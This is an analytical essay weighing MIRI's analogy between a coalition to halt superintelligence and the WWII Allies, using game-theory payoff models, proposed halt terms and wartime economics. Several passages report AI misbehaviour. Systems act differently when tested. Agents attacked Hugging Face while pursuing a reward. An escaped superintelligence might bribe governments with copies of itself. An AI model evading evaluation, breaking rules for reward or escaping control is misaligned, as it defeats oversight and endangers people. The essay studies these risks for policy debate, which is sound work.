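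Stalin ignored many warnings of a German invasion. One came from Churchill in April 1941, and Stalin took it for a British attempt to drag him into the war. A warning is less believable when it comes from a rival who would gain if the listener acted on it. Chinese officials have a similar reason to doubt American companies that warn about AI, because an agreed slowdown might preserve the American lead.

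MIRI's Chinese example shows that governments can recognise a threat and still put another one first. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, but the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, went on fighting the Communists for five more years. He stopped after two of his own generals kidnapped him in December 1936 and demanded a common front against Japan. Nationalist troops still attacked a Communist army in January 1941, during the war with Japan. An American or Chinese leader might likewise accept that AI could escape control and still fear the other country more.

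Lend-Lease, the programme under which the United States supplied its future allies, is the best evidence that a state can act before it is attacked. Roosevelt signed it into law on 11 March 1941, nine months before Pearl Harbor, and extended it to the Soviet Union that autumn. The bill was controversial, and the House of Representatives first passed it by 260 votes to 165. But by then Americans had seen Germany conquer France and bomb London. They were responding to attacks on other people, which suggests that a serious AI disaster in one country might be enough to move others to act. But sending supplies abroad did not require Americans to give up a technology they hoped to use themselves.

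Some of the essay's other examples are weaker than they look. Russia had not attacked Britain or France when they joined the Crimean War. Many Greek cities submitted to Persia or stayed neutral. Venice left its league with Spain and made a separate peace 17 months after the league's victory at Lepanto. The essay also lists only coalitions that formed, leaving out those that did not, such as the one Britain, France and the Soviet Union discussed in 1939. Its examples prove that enemies can unite against a common threat, but they are little evidence of how often this happens.

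### What the Allies kept from one another

The Allies distrusted each other even though they agreed on the enemy. In January 1942, 26 governments promised not to make a separate peace. Stalin still feared that Britain and the United States would let Germany and the Soviet Union exhaust each other, particularly as the two Western allies kept postponing the invasion of France. Roosevelt announced in January 1943 that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender, partly to reassure Stalin.

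The Allies could see whether their partners were fighting, because if one had stopped, German divisions would soon have appeared on another front. A government that secretly resumed training advanced AI might go unnoticed for much longer, so an AI coalition would depend on verification in a way the wartime alliance did not.

The United States also excluded the Soviet Union from the atomic project. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec in August 1943 that neither country would share atomic information with anyone else without the other's consent. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged them in 1944 to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before they used it, hoping to prevent an arms race. They refused and ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he was not leaking secrets. Stalin learned about the project from his spies anyway. In 1946 Congress ended most atomic cooperation with Britain.

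The largest gap in the analogy is that the alliance did not extend to the atomic bomb, the closest wartime counterpart to advanced AI. The Allies shared the tanks, aircraft and food they needed to defeat Germany, but the Americans kept to themselves the weapon that would matter most after the war. An AI coalition would have to start with the technology its members most want to use against each other.

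The alliance did not last long after victory. In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, Truman abruptly cut Lend-Lease shipments to the Soviet Union, and British planners, at Churchill's request, completed a study of a surprise attack on Soviet forces. Three years later, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and says members should plan early for what comes next. It cites the Bretton Woods conference of July 1944, where the Allies designed the post-war financial system. Soviet delegates took part, but their government never ratified the agreements. The planning served the Western Allies well but did little to hold the whole alliance together.

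An AI coalition might last longer than the wartime alliance, because the danger would remain for as long as people had the chips and knowledge to build superintelligence. But no event like Germany's surrender would mark the end of the danger, so members would have to agree on when AI was safe enough to resume development. The first country to believe it had solved the problem would have the most to gain by leaving.

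### An enemy inside the coalition

In the essay, MIRI acknowledges that critics could say the threat from superintelligence is not clear, external or defeatable. To the objection that it is not external, MIRI replies that it is easy to imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign power. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, who used it when describing the benefits that powerful AI could bring.

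The wartime alliance is a useful comparison only after people have lost control of AI. Until then, the threat is companies in the coalition's own member states. These companies employ the states' citizens, pay taxes and work with their armed forces. Britain did not have to shut down one of its most valuable industries to oppose Hitler. Governments sometimes act against their own companies to address a common danger, as when they phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but nobody expected those chemicals to decide the balance of power.

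An escaped superintelligence might also try to divide the coalition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Lukas Gloor's suggestion that the AI could send copies of its code to weaker governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Hitler made a similar offer in 1939, when he let Stalin share in conquering Poland. Kluth points out that Cold War game theory assumed human players and a technology with no will of its own, so it no longer works if AI models become players too.

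MIRI barely answers the third objection, saying only that one can also imagine the "resounding defeat" of such an adversary. Rendall and colleagues think that people trying to control a determined superintelligence would be like small children trying to control an adult, and that the only chance to stop it would come before it reached that level. If they are right, the coalition could defeat AI projects but not a superintelligence. Projects are much easier targets because they need buildings, electricity and staff.

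Winning would then mean preventing something indefinitely, and governments would have no battlefield victories to show the public paying for the effort. Prevention would also become harder as better algorithms reduced the hardware a project needed. MIRI's plan to stop research as well as training would slow that trend, but governments would have to restrict scientific work that looks much like ordinary computer science.

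### Whether the danger is clear enough

MIRI answers the objection that the threat is not clear by saying that it will become clearer with time, it hopes soon enough for governments to act. Some evidence supports this forecast. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find signs of growing concern among the public and governments. In one poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. In 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration in Britain that raised the possibility of catastrophic harm from advanced AI.

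The evidence is weaker for governments than for the public. Roussel and colleagues count President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as part of the trend, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Tests may also become harder to interpret as AI improves. According to Rendall and colleagues, the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently, so a more dangerous system could look safer. They add that success in controlling early systems might make governments complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have done.

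People therefore look for an event that would settle the matter for AI, as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb, but no comparable event has happened. On 6 August 1945 a single bomb destroyed most of the city and killed at least 70,000 people, and after that nobody could reasonably doubt what the weapon could do.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the nearest thing so far to a common threat from AI. Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. Many earlier examples came from artificial tests, but Hugging Face was a real company that had not agreed to take part. The attack makes it harder to argue that AI agents will misbehave only in a laboratory. However, nobody died, and the agents were still working on their assigned task, so the attack does not show whether a more capable system would pursue its own aims or resist being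 stopped.

The political response was also limited. The United States and China agreed in September to set up their incident channel, but that month Trump was still insisting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The incidents of 2026 led governments to talk about accidents, but neither country has said it fears losing control of AI more than losing the race.

Even a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima might not be enough to form a coalition. The bombing was followed by the Baruch Plan, but also by a much larger Soviet bomb programme, because it had shown how valuable the weapon was as well as how terrible. An AI system that did enormous damage on its owner's orders could have the same effect. A coalition would be more likely to form after an accident that hurt the system's developers and gained them nothing. Chernobyl was such an accident, and it quickly led to the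 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wants governments to agree on safety standards before a crisis, unlike the nuclear hotline, which they agreed on only after one. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that common ground already exists, since neither the United States nor China would benefit if the other lost control of its AI. That is probably true, but each might still accept some risk of losing control to win the race.

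### A model of racing and restraint

The following model is the author's own, and its numbers are arbitrary. Two rival powers each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If at least one races, there is a probability q of a catastrophe that costs both of them 100. Otherwise, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10. Two racers have equal odds of winning, and a power that races alone wins. The expected payoffs are

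racing alone: 10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q

both racing: −100 × q

holding back alone: −10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q.

In the first two rows of the table, the risk does not depend on how many powers race, but in the third, a second racer increases it.

| Risk of catastrophe | Racing alone | Both racing | Holding back alone | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −5 | −14.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −12 | −20 | −28 | Assurance game |
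| 5% with one racer, 20% with two | 4.5 | −20 | −14.5 | Chicken |

At a risk of 5%, each power does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing brings 4.5 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −5 instead of −14.5 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get −5, although both would have preferred the 0 from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this view of the race to its supporters, then argue against it. They warn that only the order of the payoffs in such a table means much, which also applies to the figures used here.

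At 20%, racing alone is worth −12, so a power will hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. If it expects its rival to race, it will race too, because −20 is better than −28. Holding back would not remove the danger the rival has already created, and it would guarantee defeat if the catastrophe did not happen. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and both powers prefer mutual restraint.

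In this model, the same race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when governments think the risk is one in eleven, or about 9%, because racing alone is then worth nothing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on strategic dilemmas, instead treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

### Why agreeing on the danger is not enough

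Two powers that both put the risk at 20% could still end up racing if each doubted the other. Let c be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then the better choice when

c > (1 − q) / (10 × q).

At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a power must think its rival is at least 40% likely to hold back before it will do the same. The figure is 90% at a 10% risk and 10% at a 50% risk. Each side needs less assurance as the danger grows, but it needs some unless catastrophe is certain.

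Katzke and Futerman (2025) similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it could lead to war, loss of control or a dictatorship at home, and that verification could therefore be far from perfect and still suffice. How much confidence each side needs depends heavily on the payoffs and the perceived danger. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the order that fits their text, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone, so each side would need only about 11% confidence that the other would hold back. But governments that saw the danger as only slightly above the 9% threshold would demand something close to proof.

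Governments would also demand more confidence in their rivals if they dreaded defeat more. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. If a government considered defeat as bad as catastrophe, at −100, then with a 20% risk it would need to be about 79% confident in its rival instead of 40%. MIRI hopes that rivalry will fade as people come to fear AI, but where it does not, even rivals who agree completely about the risk will need much better verification.

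Roussel and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, each power chooses between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to maximise safety. By their formulas, if two evenly matched powers are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. At about 8.9 times, each power pauses even if the other races, so neither needs assurance that the other will pause.

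The main reason for the difference is that a power that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model can still win. With those settings, it has about an 18% chance of beating a racing rival, and any such win is safe. This reasonably describes a government that slows down to take more care. But under the halt MIRI proposes, a country that stopped would not be developing superintelligence, so it could not make the world safer by getting there first. MIRI's proposal therefore needs more assurance than the model suggests.

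### When a second racer makes things worse

So far, the risk has been the same whether one power races or two. Competition could increase it by leaving each side less time for safety work. Brundage wrote in 2025 that AI companies were giving outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes delayed releasing models for many months. He attributed the change partly to competition.

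If the risk is 5% with one racer and 20% with two, the game becomes Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each power does best by racing alone, which gives it 4.5. But if its rival is certain to race, it does better to hold back and get −14.5 than to race and get −20. The two stable outcomes are those in which one power races and the other holds back.

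Each side then has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop, for example by publicly committing huge sums or passing laws that make a slowdown difficult. If both do this, they get the worst outcome. Kluth connects Chicken with Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can sensibly threaten to start a fire, but either can raise the risk of one. The weaker side does not always give way, as Stalin's response to the American nuclear monopoly showed.

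The game of Chicken also suggests a reason to be wary of a coalition that only one side joins. If the United States stopped because a two-sided race was too dangerous, its restraint would lower the risk but give China no reason to follow. China might instead decide that racing had become fairly safe. The same could happen with the roles reversed.

### A single sceptical power

MIRI's plausible future has one superpower convinced of the danger and another with enough doubt to hesitate, which in the model means it puts the risk above about 9%. If one power instead puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%, the sceptic races whatever its rival does. The worried power knows this and races too, although it values the result at −20 and would much prefer that both held back. One sceptical government is therefore enough to prevent restraint, however well the other understands the danger. More countries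 or companies would make this more likely, since the least cautious of them could determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues discuss this problem as the "unilateralist's curse".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, consider almost the same case in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse and that any state that understood this would refuse to race. This follows from their premise, because at a 95% risk a power would need only about half a per cent of confidence in its rival. But neither Washington nor Beijing has endorsed a risk estimate anywhere near that high.

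Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a coalition could change a sceptic's incentives by making clear that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives. In the model, the sceptic gains 4.5 by racing alone, so an expected penalty larger than that would stop it. A 50% chance of a penalty of 10 would be enough. This could well work against a small or isolated state. Their precedent is the American strike in June 2025 on the nuclear sites of Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. If the sceptic were the United States or China, the coalition would be threatening the country most able to retaliate.

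A sceptical superpower might still accept a bargain, because it prefers mutual restraint (a payoff of 0) to a mutual race (−5). It would hold back if it expected its rival to do the same, but to notice quickly and resume racing if the superpower broke the deal. Kluth remarks that rational players can reach a stable result in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. But a race to superintelligence might have only one decisive round, so each side would have to detect cheating before the other reached superintelligence.

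This bargain fails if the sceptic is confident of winning. At a 5% risk, a power that believes it has more than about a 76% chance of victory would rather both sides race than both hold back, and would reject even a perfectly verified agreement. An American government that trusted its lead and doubted the danger could easily be in that position. At a 20% risk, even a power certain to win would prefer that both hold back.

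The model also leaves out the ordinary benefits of AI, which make restraint harder. Suppose avoiding catastrophe brings each side an extra 6 in medicines and economic growth, whoever wins. At a 5% risk, a mutual race is then worth 0.7 to each, which is better than mutual restraint. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and no treaty could improve on it, because both sides prefer to race. An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) begins from the same kind of game, in which two players who both develop AI unsafely do better in each round than two who both develop it safely. But the danger accumulates over the race, and under the experiment's payoffs, unsafe development leaves both players worse off once the total risk passes about 13%. A government that judged each new model separately could miss this accumulated risk.

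Safety research can make a race less harmful but also more likely. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing it with rivals, as the United States did in the Cold War with devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the model, research that cut the risk from 20% to 5% would raise the payoff of a mutual race from −20 to −5. It would also turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, so that each side would race even if it trusted the other. The research would still be worth having, but governments that wanted a halt would be wise to agree on one before the danger seemed to shrink.

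Lowering the perceived stakes of the race could also make restraint possible, even if a sceptic remains unconvinced that AI is dangerous. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that advanced AI would let a country escape nuclear retaliation, since its rivals could find other ways to deliver their weapons. He concludes that the prospect of a decisive advantage does not justify an intensive arms race, though he takes no position on loss of control. If his argument reduced the stakes of winning and losing from 10 to 3, restraint would become stable at a risk of about 3% instead of 9%. A government that put the risk at only 5% would then have a reason to hold back, provided it trusted its rival to do the same.

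## Shared sacrifice and coordinated control

Even if the United States and China trusted each other enough to stop developing more capable AI, each would have to persuade its own companies, workers and voters to make sacrifices. Some supporters of a halt point out that people sacrificed far more in the Second World War. Whether the comparison supports their case depends on what they are asking for, which ranges from a ban lasting decades to an extra year or two of caution.

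### The terms of a halt

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how governments could carry out such a ban. The authors work at MIRI, and theirs is the agreement that MIRI's essay on wartime coalitions defends. The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of its governing council. Its main terms are:

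- Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller ones.
- Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips.
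- Governments would prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. They would check on researchers through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.
- If a state or company carried on regardless, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project by other means.

The limit on training is strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and surprised American officials in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

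Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include restrictions because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the limit on training. At the rate of progress they cite, a run too small to need monitoring could match one at today's 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

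The halt could last for decades. One condition for ending it might be several years of success in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the plan, and suggest building up to it in stages.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want a long global ban on advanced AI development. *Shut It Down*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this the only real path forward. They use the Cold War mainly as a lesson in persuasion. *Keep the Coalition Large* credits the absence of a third world war partly to East and West agreeing that nuclear war was a realistic threat, and concludes that campaigners against superintelligence should work with people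 who disagree with them about AI art or military drones. This is good advice for a campaign, but it is less help in predicting what governments will do, because the superpowers had seen Hiroshima and each knew that the other could retaliate.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for much less. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because companies increasingly use AI to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents that misbehaved similarly could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

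Amodei's plan has three steps. Leading companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with China, while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

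Employees of leading AI companies have also addressed pacing in an open letter. By early December, Amodei had published a second essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the US and Chinese governments did not. Trump refused to slow down, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

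Companies postpone products for ordinary commercial reasons, so a delay of a year or two hardly needs a wartime precedent. The precedent matters much more for MIRI's proposed halt, under which people would give up something valuable for perhaps a generation.

### Rationing and price controls

American factories hired millions of people during the war and paid them well, but there was less for them to buy. If the government had done nothing, prices would have risen, workers would have asked for higher wages, and prices would have risen again. So in April 1942 the government ordered shops not to charge more for most goods than they had in March.

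Under price controls alone, goods would have gone to whoever reached the front of the queue or knew the shopkeeper. More than 5,000 local boards, staffed mostly by volunteers, handed out ration coupons that gave everyone a share. *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model* (Rockoff, 2016) describes the system as a bargain in which unions promised not to strike, employers promised not to lock workers out, and the government held down prices and wages.

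Economists often suggest letting people sell coupons they don't need, which would leave both buyer and seller better off. As far as Rockoff knows, the American government never allowed this, perhaps because rich families could have bought their way out of the sacrifice.

Some sacrifices did more for morale than for the war. After Japan captured the plantations that supplied most American rubber, the public responded eagerly to a drive to collect old tyres and rubber mats. Factories could turn little of this into new tyres, and the shortage ended only when the government built a synthetic rubber industry. Soap makers paid for a similar campaign to save cooking fat because they feared that rationing would teach customers to use less soap. Officials told people that the fat was for explosives, but the makers of explosives were sure of getting enough. Public enthusiasm is therefore poor evidence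 that a sacrifice, or any measure against AI, is useful.

Rockoff judges the controls fairly successful while the war united the country, but evasion gradually became a problem. Landlords put off repairs, and sweet makers shrank their chocolate bars. Manufacturers stopped making cheap clothes and sold only expensive ones, at legal prices, which hurt poor families most. Illegal shops known as "meat easies" sold meat without ration coupons. The black market in meat grew as the war went on and weakened support for the whole system.

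### Taxes, bonds and the draft

Taxes paid for almost half of the American war effort. According to a VoxEU column by an economic historian, the number of households paying income tax rose sixfold, and even families in poverty began to pay. From 1943 employers deducted the tax from wages, so most people never had the money in hand.

About 85 million Americans bought war bonds. The most popular kind cost $18.75 and paid $25 after ten years, a return of about 2.9% a year. VoxEU puts wartime inflation at 5% a year by official prices and 9% by other estimates, so the bonds lost purchasing power during the war. Few buyers would have foreseen this. Rockoff thinks that the government relied on borrowing partly to hide the cost of the war, and that the public blamed profiteers for inflation that official policy had caused.

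Conscription was the heaviest demand. Congress introduced a draft in September 1940, after Germany had conquered France, but limited service to a year. When Roosevelt asked for longer terms in August 1941, the House of Representatives agreed by a single vote, 203 to 202. After Pearl Harbor the draft met little opposition, and the government drafted about ten million men. They typically earned about two-thirds as much as an unskilled worker at home. Over 400,000 members of the armed forces died and another 670,000 were wounded.

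The votes of 1940 and 1941 are more relevant to AI than anything that came later, because the danger was still a matter of judgement. Like Lend-Lease, they show that a democracy can act before it is attacked. They also show how narrow the majority for compulsory sacrifice can be.

### Did civilians consume less?

Using better estimates of prices than the official figures, the VoxEU column finds that private consumption per person was lower throughout the war than in 1940, when the country was still recovering from the Depression. The official figures show no change between 1941 and 1944, but they do not allow for worse goods at the same price, the trouble of obtaining rationed food, or cars and refrigerators that nobody could buy. People also worked more, with the average week in manufacturing rising from 38 hours to 45.

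Rockoff accepts that the official figures mislead, but he thinks the war did not seriously damage Americans' living standards. Mason, in *Guns and Ice Cream*, points out that civilians ate 154 pounds of meat per person in 1944, up from 142 in 1940, and that they also ate more ice cream. Both accounts can be right, since a family could eat better than before the war while waiting for a new car.

If consumption held up, the war is weak evidence that civilians will accept a real fall in their standard of living. If it fell, civilians accepted this while they had secure jobs, growing savings and the prospect of spending them after victory. A halt on AI would not automatically bring these compensations. But it would not take away anything people already had, and people usually mind forgoing a possible gain less than losing something they own.

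### What the 40% figure shows

MIRI says the Second World War, at its peak, cost the United States more than 40% of annual GDP. The figure is sound on one common measure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) puts national defence above 40% of GDP in both 1943 and 1944. Daggett's report for Congress, *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010), gives 37.5% for all defence spending in 1945, which he treats as the peak year, and 35.8% for the war alone. For the war-only figure, he subtracted the armed forces' average prewar spending. He also left out veterans' benefits, interest on war debt and aid to allies.

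Americans gave up less than 40% of their normal output to support defence spending of 40% of GDP, because some of the war production came from longer hours and from people who had been unemployed. VoxEU cites an estimate by the economist Robert Barro that each dollar of war spending displaced about 40 cents of private activity, which implies a total of about 16% of GDP. A later study suggests about 70 cents per dollar, which would make the total 28%.

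Even 16% is a great deal, and it shows that a democracy can bear such a cost. MIRI uses the figure to make roughly this point and expects a halt to cost far less than the war. But the figure cannot show that a halt would be worth its cost. By Daggett's estimate, the Vietnam War cost 2.3% of GDP at its peak in 1968, the same share that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026, and many Americans concluded that the war was not worth fighting.

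This investment is a poor measure of what a halt would cost, because AI may be worth much more or much less than it costs to build. If companies cancelled a data centre, the builders, steel and electricity could be used for something else. Society would therefore lose the value of the AI minus the value of what those resources produced instead. The following sums are arbitrary and assume that a halt cancels $100 billion of AI investment.

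| What the AI would have been worth | What the resources produce instead | Loss from the halt |
|---|---|---|
| $130 billion | $105 billion | $25 billion |
| $130 billion | Nothing, because they stand idle | $130 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $105 billion | $895 billion |

The cancelled investment is $100 billion in every row, but the loss varies more than thirtyfold. A full account would also add the cost of enforcement and subtract any harm the AI would have done.

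### Goods made and goods forgone

Mobilisation produced things, while a halt would only prevent them. But tanks and shells were no use to civilians, and the armed forces destroyed, abandoned or stored most of what they received. The more important difference is that industry profited from mobilisation. Rockoff calls the war economy a gold rush because the government paid high prices and took the risk out of war contracts. Real after-tax corporate profits in 1940 matched those of 1929, a very good year, and exceeded them every year from 1941 through 1944. Car makers gave up their civilian customers but gained a better one in the government, whereas AI companies under a halt would have no such replacement.

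The forgone benefits could also be very large. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI among the downsides of their plan. People could still use today's models, and a successful halt would only postpone the other benefits, but they would come too late for people who die in the meantime.

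Whether a halt is worth its cost depends on how much it lowers the chance of human extinction, as a rough calculation shows, again with arbitrary numbers. Suppose a halt lasts 20 years and costs 2% of world output each year, for a total of 0.4 of a year's output. If it lowers the chance of extinction by five percentage points, and we count only the next 50 years of output as lost in an extinction, the expected benefit is 2.5 years' output, or about six times the cost. If it lowers the chance by only half a point, the expected benefit is 0.25 of a year's output, which is less than the cost.

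The cost may be much higher than 2%. If AI would otherwise have added one percentage point to annual growth, the loss over 20 years would be about 2.2 years' output, and even the five-point reduction would barely justify the halt. Many people would value human survival at more than 50 years of output, which would strengthen the case. We can't estimate any of these numbers from the Second World War.

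### Whether the danger is real

The British and Americans accepted rationing to fight an enemy they knew existed, but experts still disagree about the danger from superintelligence. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book finds its central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, say they cannot comfortably judge much of the argument when so many experts disagree. They share Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about the reckless pace of development but are less hopeful that the world can delay superintelligence until it is safe.

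Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. New AI methods may come quickly, but people and organisations adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that this leaves time to keep AI under control with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They oppose confining AI to a few trusted hands because it would concentrate power and leave society fragile if the controls failed, and would rather make society more resilient.

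Slow adoption is good protection against a system that does harm only when somebody relies on it. It would not have helped Hugging Face, which had not adopted the agents that attacked it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better security would have stopped the agents, and that no superintelligence was involved. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences can always keep up. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against, and hackers with AI might attack before defenders had fixed every weakness.

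Their main answer to the disagreement is that governments need not be certain. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

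This is a strong argument for taking the danger seriously, and expert disagreement does little to weaken it. But most respondents in the same survey put the chance below 10%. The case for a halt also depends on how much of the risk it would remove, which is less than the whole if someone might cheat or if enforcement might start a war. A sceptic who accepts the 10% could still prefer the slower pace that Amodei wants over a halt.

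### Unequal costs

The burden of the war was very unequal, and a soldier might lose his life while a manufacturer made record profits. The government responded to complaints by taxing excess profits and taking back some of contractors' earnings. It also gave rich and poor the same ration coupons. People tolerated a good deal of inequality because they could see the government making some effort to limit it.

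AI companies and their investors, who include many ordinary savers through their pensions, would lose the most from a halt. Data-centre builders and chipmakers would lose work. Illustrators, programmers and others whose jobs AI threatens might be relieved. Governments could compensate the losers, as they covered the risks of wartime contractors. Buying ten million advanced chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each would cost about $310 billion, or roughly 1% of annual American output. Governments would not have to buy them all, because owners could still use chips to run existing models. Shareholders who invested in the hope of superintelligence would want much more than the price of the chips, but governments do not normally compensate investors for profits they only expected to make.

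Poorer countries have the best grounds for complaint. A country with few doctors or teachers may have more to gain from better AI than a rich one, yet it did nothing to create the danger and would have no vote on the council at first. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once they understand the risk, encouraged by security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, where necessary, sanctions. Access would be valuable because many countries have barely begun to use existing AI, but sanctions would be much harder to present as shared sacrifice.

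### A halt without a victory

The United States was at war for less than four years, but Rockoff regards price controls as a "wasting asset" even over that period. They collapsed soon after victory. Autoworkers, miners, railway workers and Hollywood actors went on strike. Each time officials allowed a higher price or wage to end a strike, they weakened the principle of equal sacrifice. In 1946 ranchers kept their cattle off the market because they expected price controls to end, and the resulting meat shortage infuriated the public.

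AI companies could behave like the ranchers. If they expected a halt to end in a particular year, they could stockpile chips, energy contracts and permitted research to race as soon as it ended. The postponed progress might then arrive all at once.

Rockoff, writing about climate change, also doubts that people will make the same sacrifices against an enemy they cannot personify. Superintelligence is easier to picture as an enemy, as many films show, but people would never encounter it if a halt succeeded. Borrowing spread the cost of a short war over later years, but it would be a poor way to pay for a burden that lasted for decades.

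Britain is a partial counterexample, since it kept some rationing until 1954, nine years after the war. The policy grew unpopular and helped bring down the government that maintained it. Long prohibitions have a better record when they barely affect ordinary people's daily lives. Most states have gone without nuclear weapons for more than fifty years under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and few of their citizens notice. A ban on training new models might eventually go unnoticed too, provided people did not keep hearing about cures they could have had.

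The advocates do not expect a halt to last indefinitely. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers "No" to the question of whether monitoring can go on forever. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the time to find another way out, which might include making humans smarter so that they can solve alignment. Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a rival is secretly building superintelligence and the risk of ending the halt to build it themselves.

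### Emergency powers

On 19 February 1942 Roosevelt authorised the Army to remove anyone it chose from military zones. The Army used this power to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens, and the government held most of them in camps for years without charge. The Census Bureau helped by telling the Army how many of them lived in each neighbourhood, using answers people had given to the 1940 census for other purposes. The Supreme Court upheld the removals in 1944. Government lawyers had not told the judges about a naval intelligence report that described only a small minority as a possible danger. In 1988 Congress apologised and awarded each survivor $20,000.

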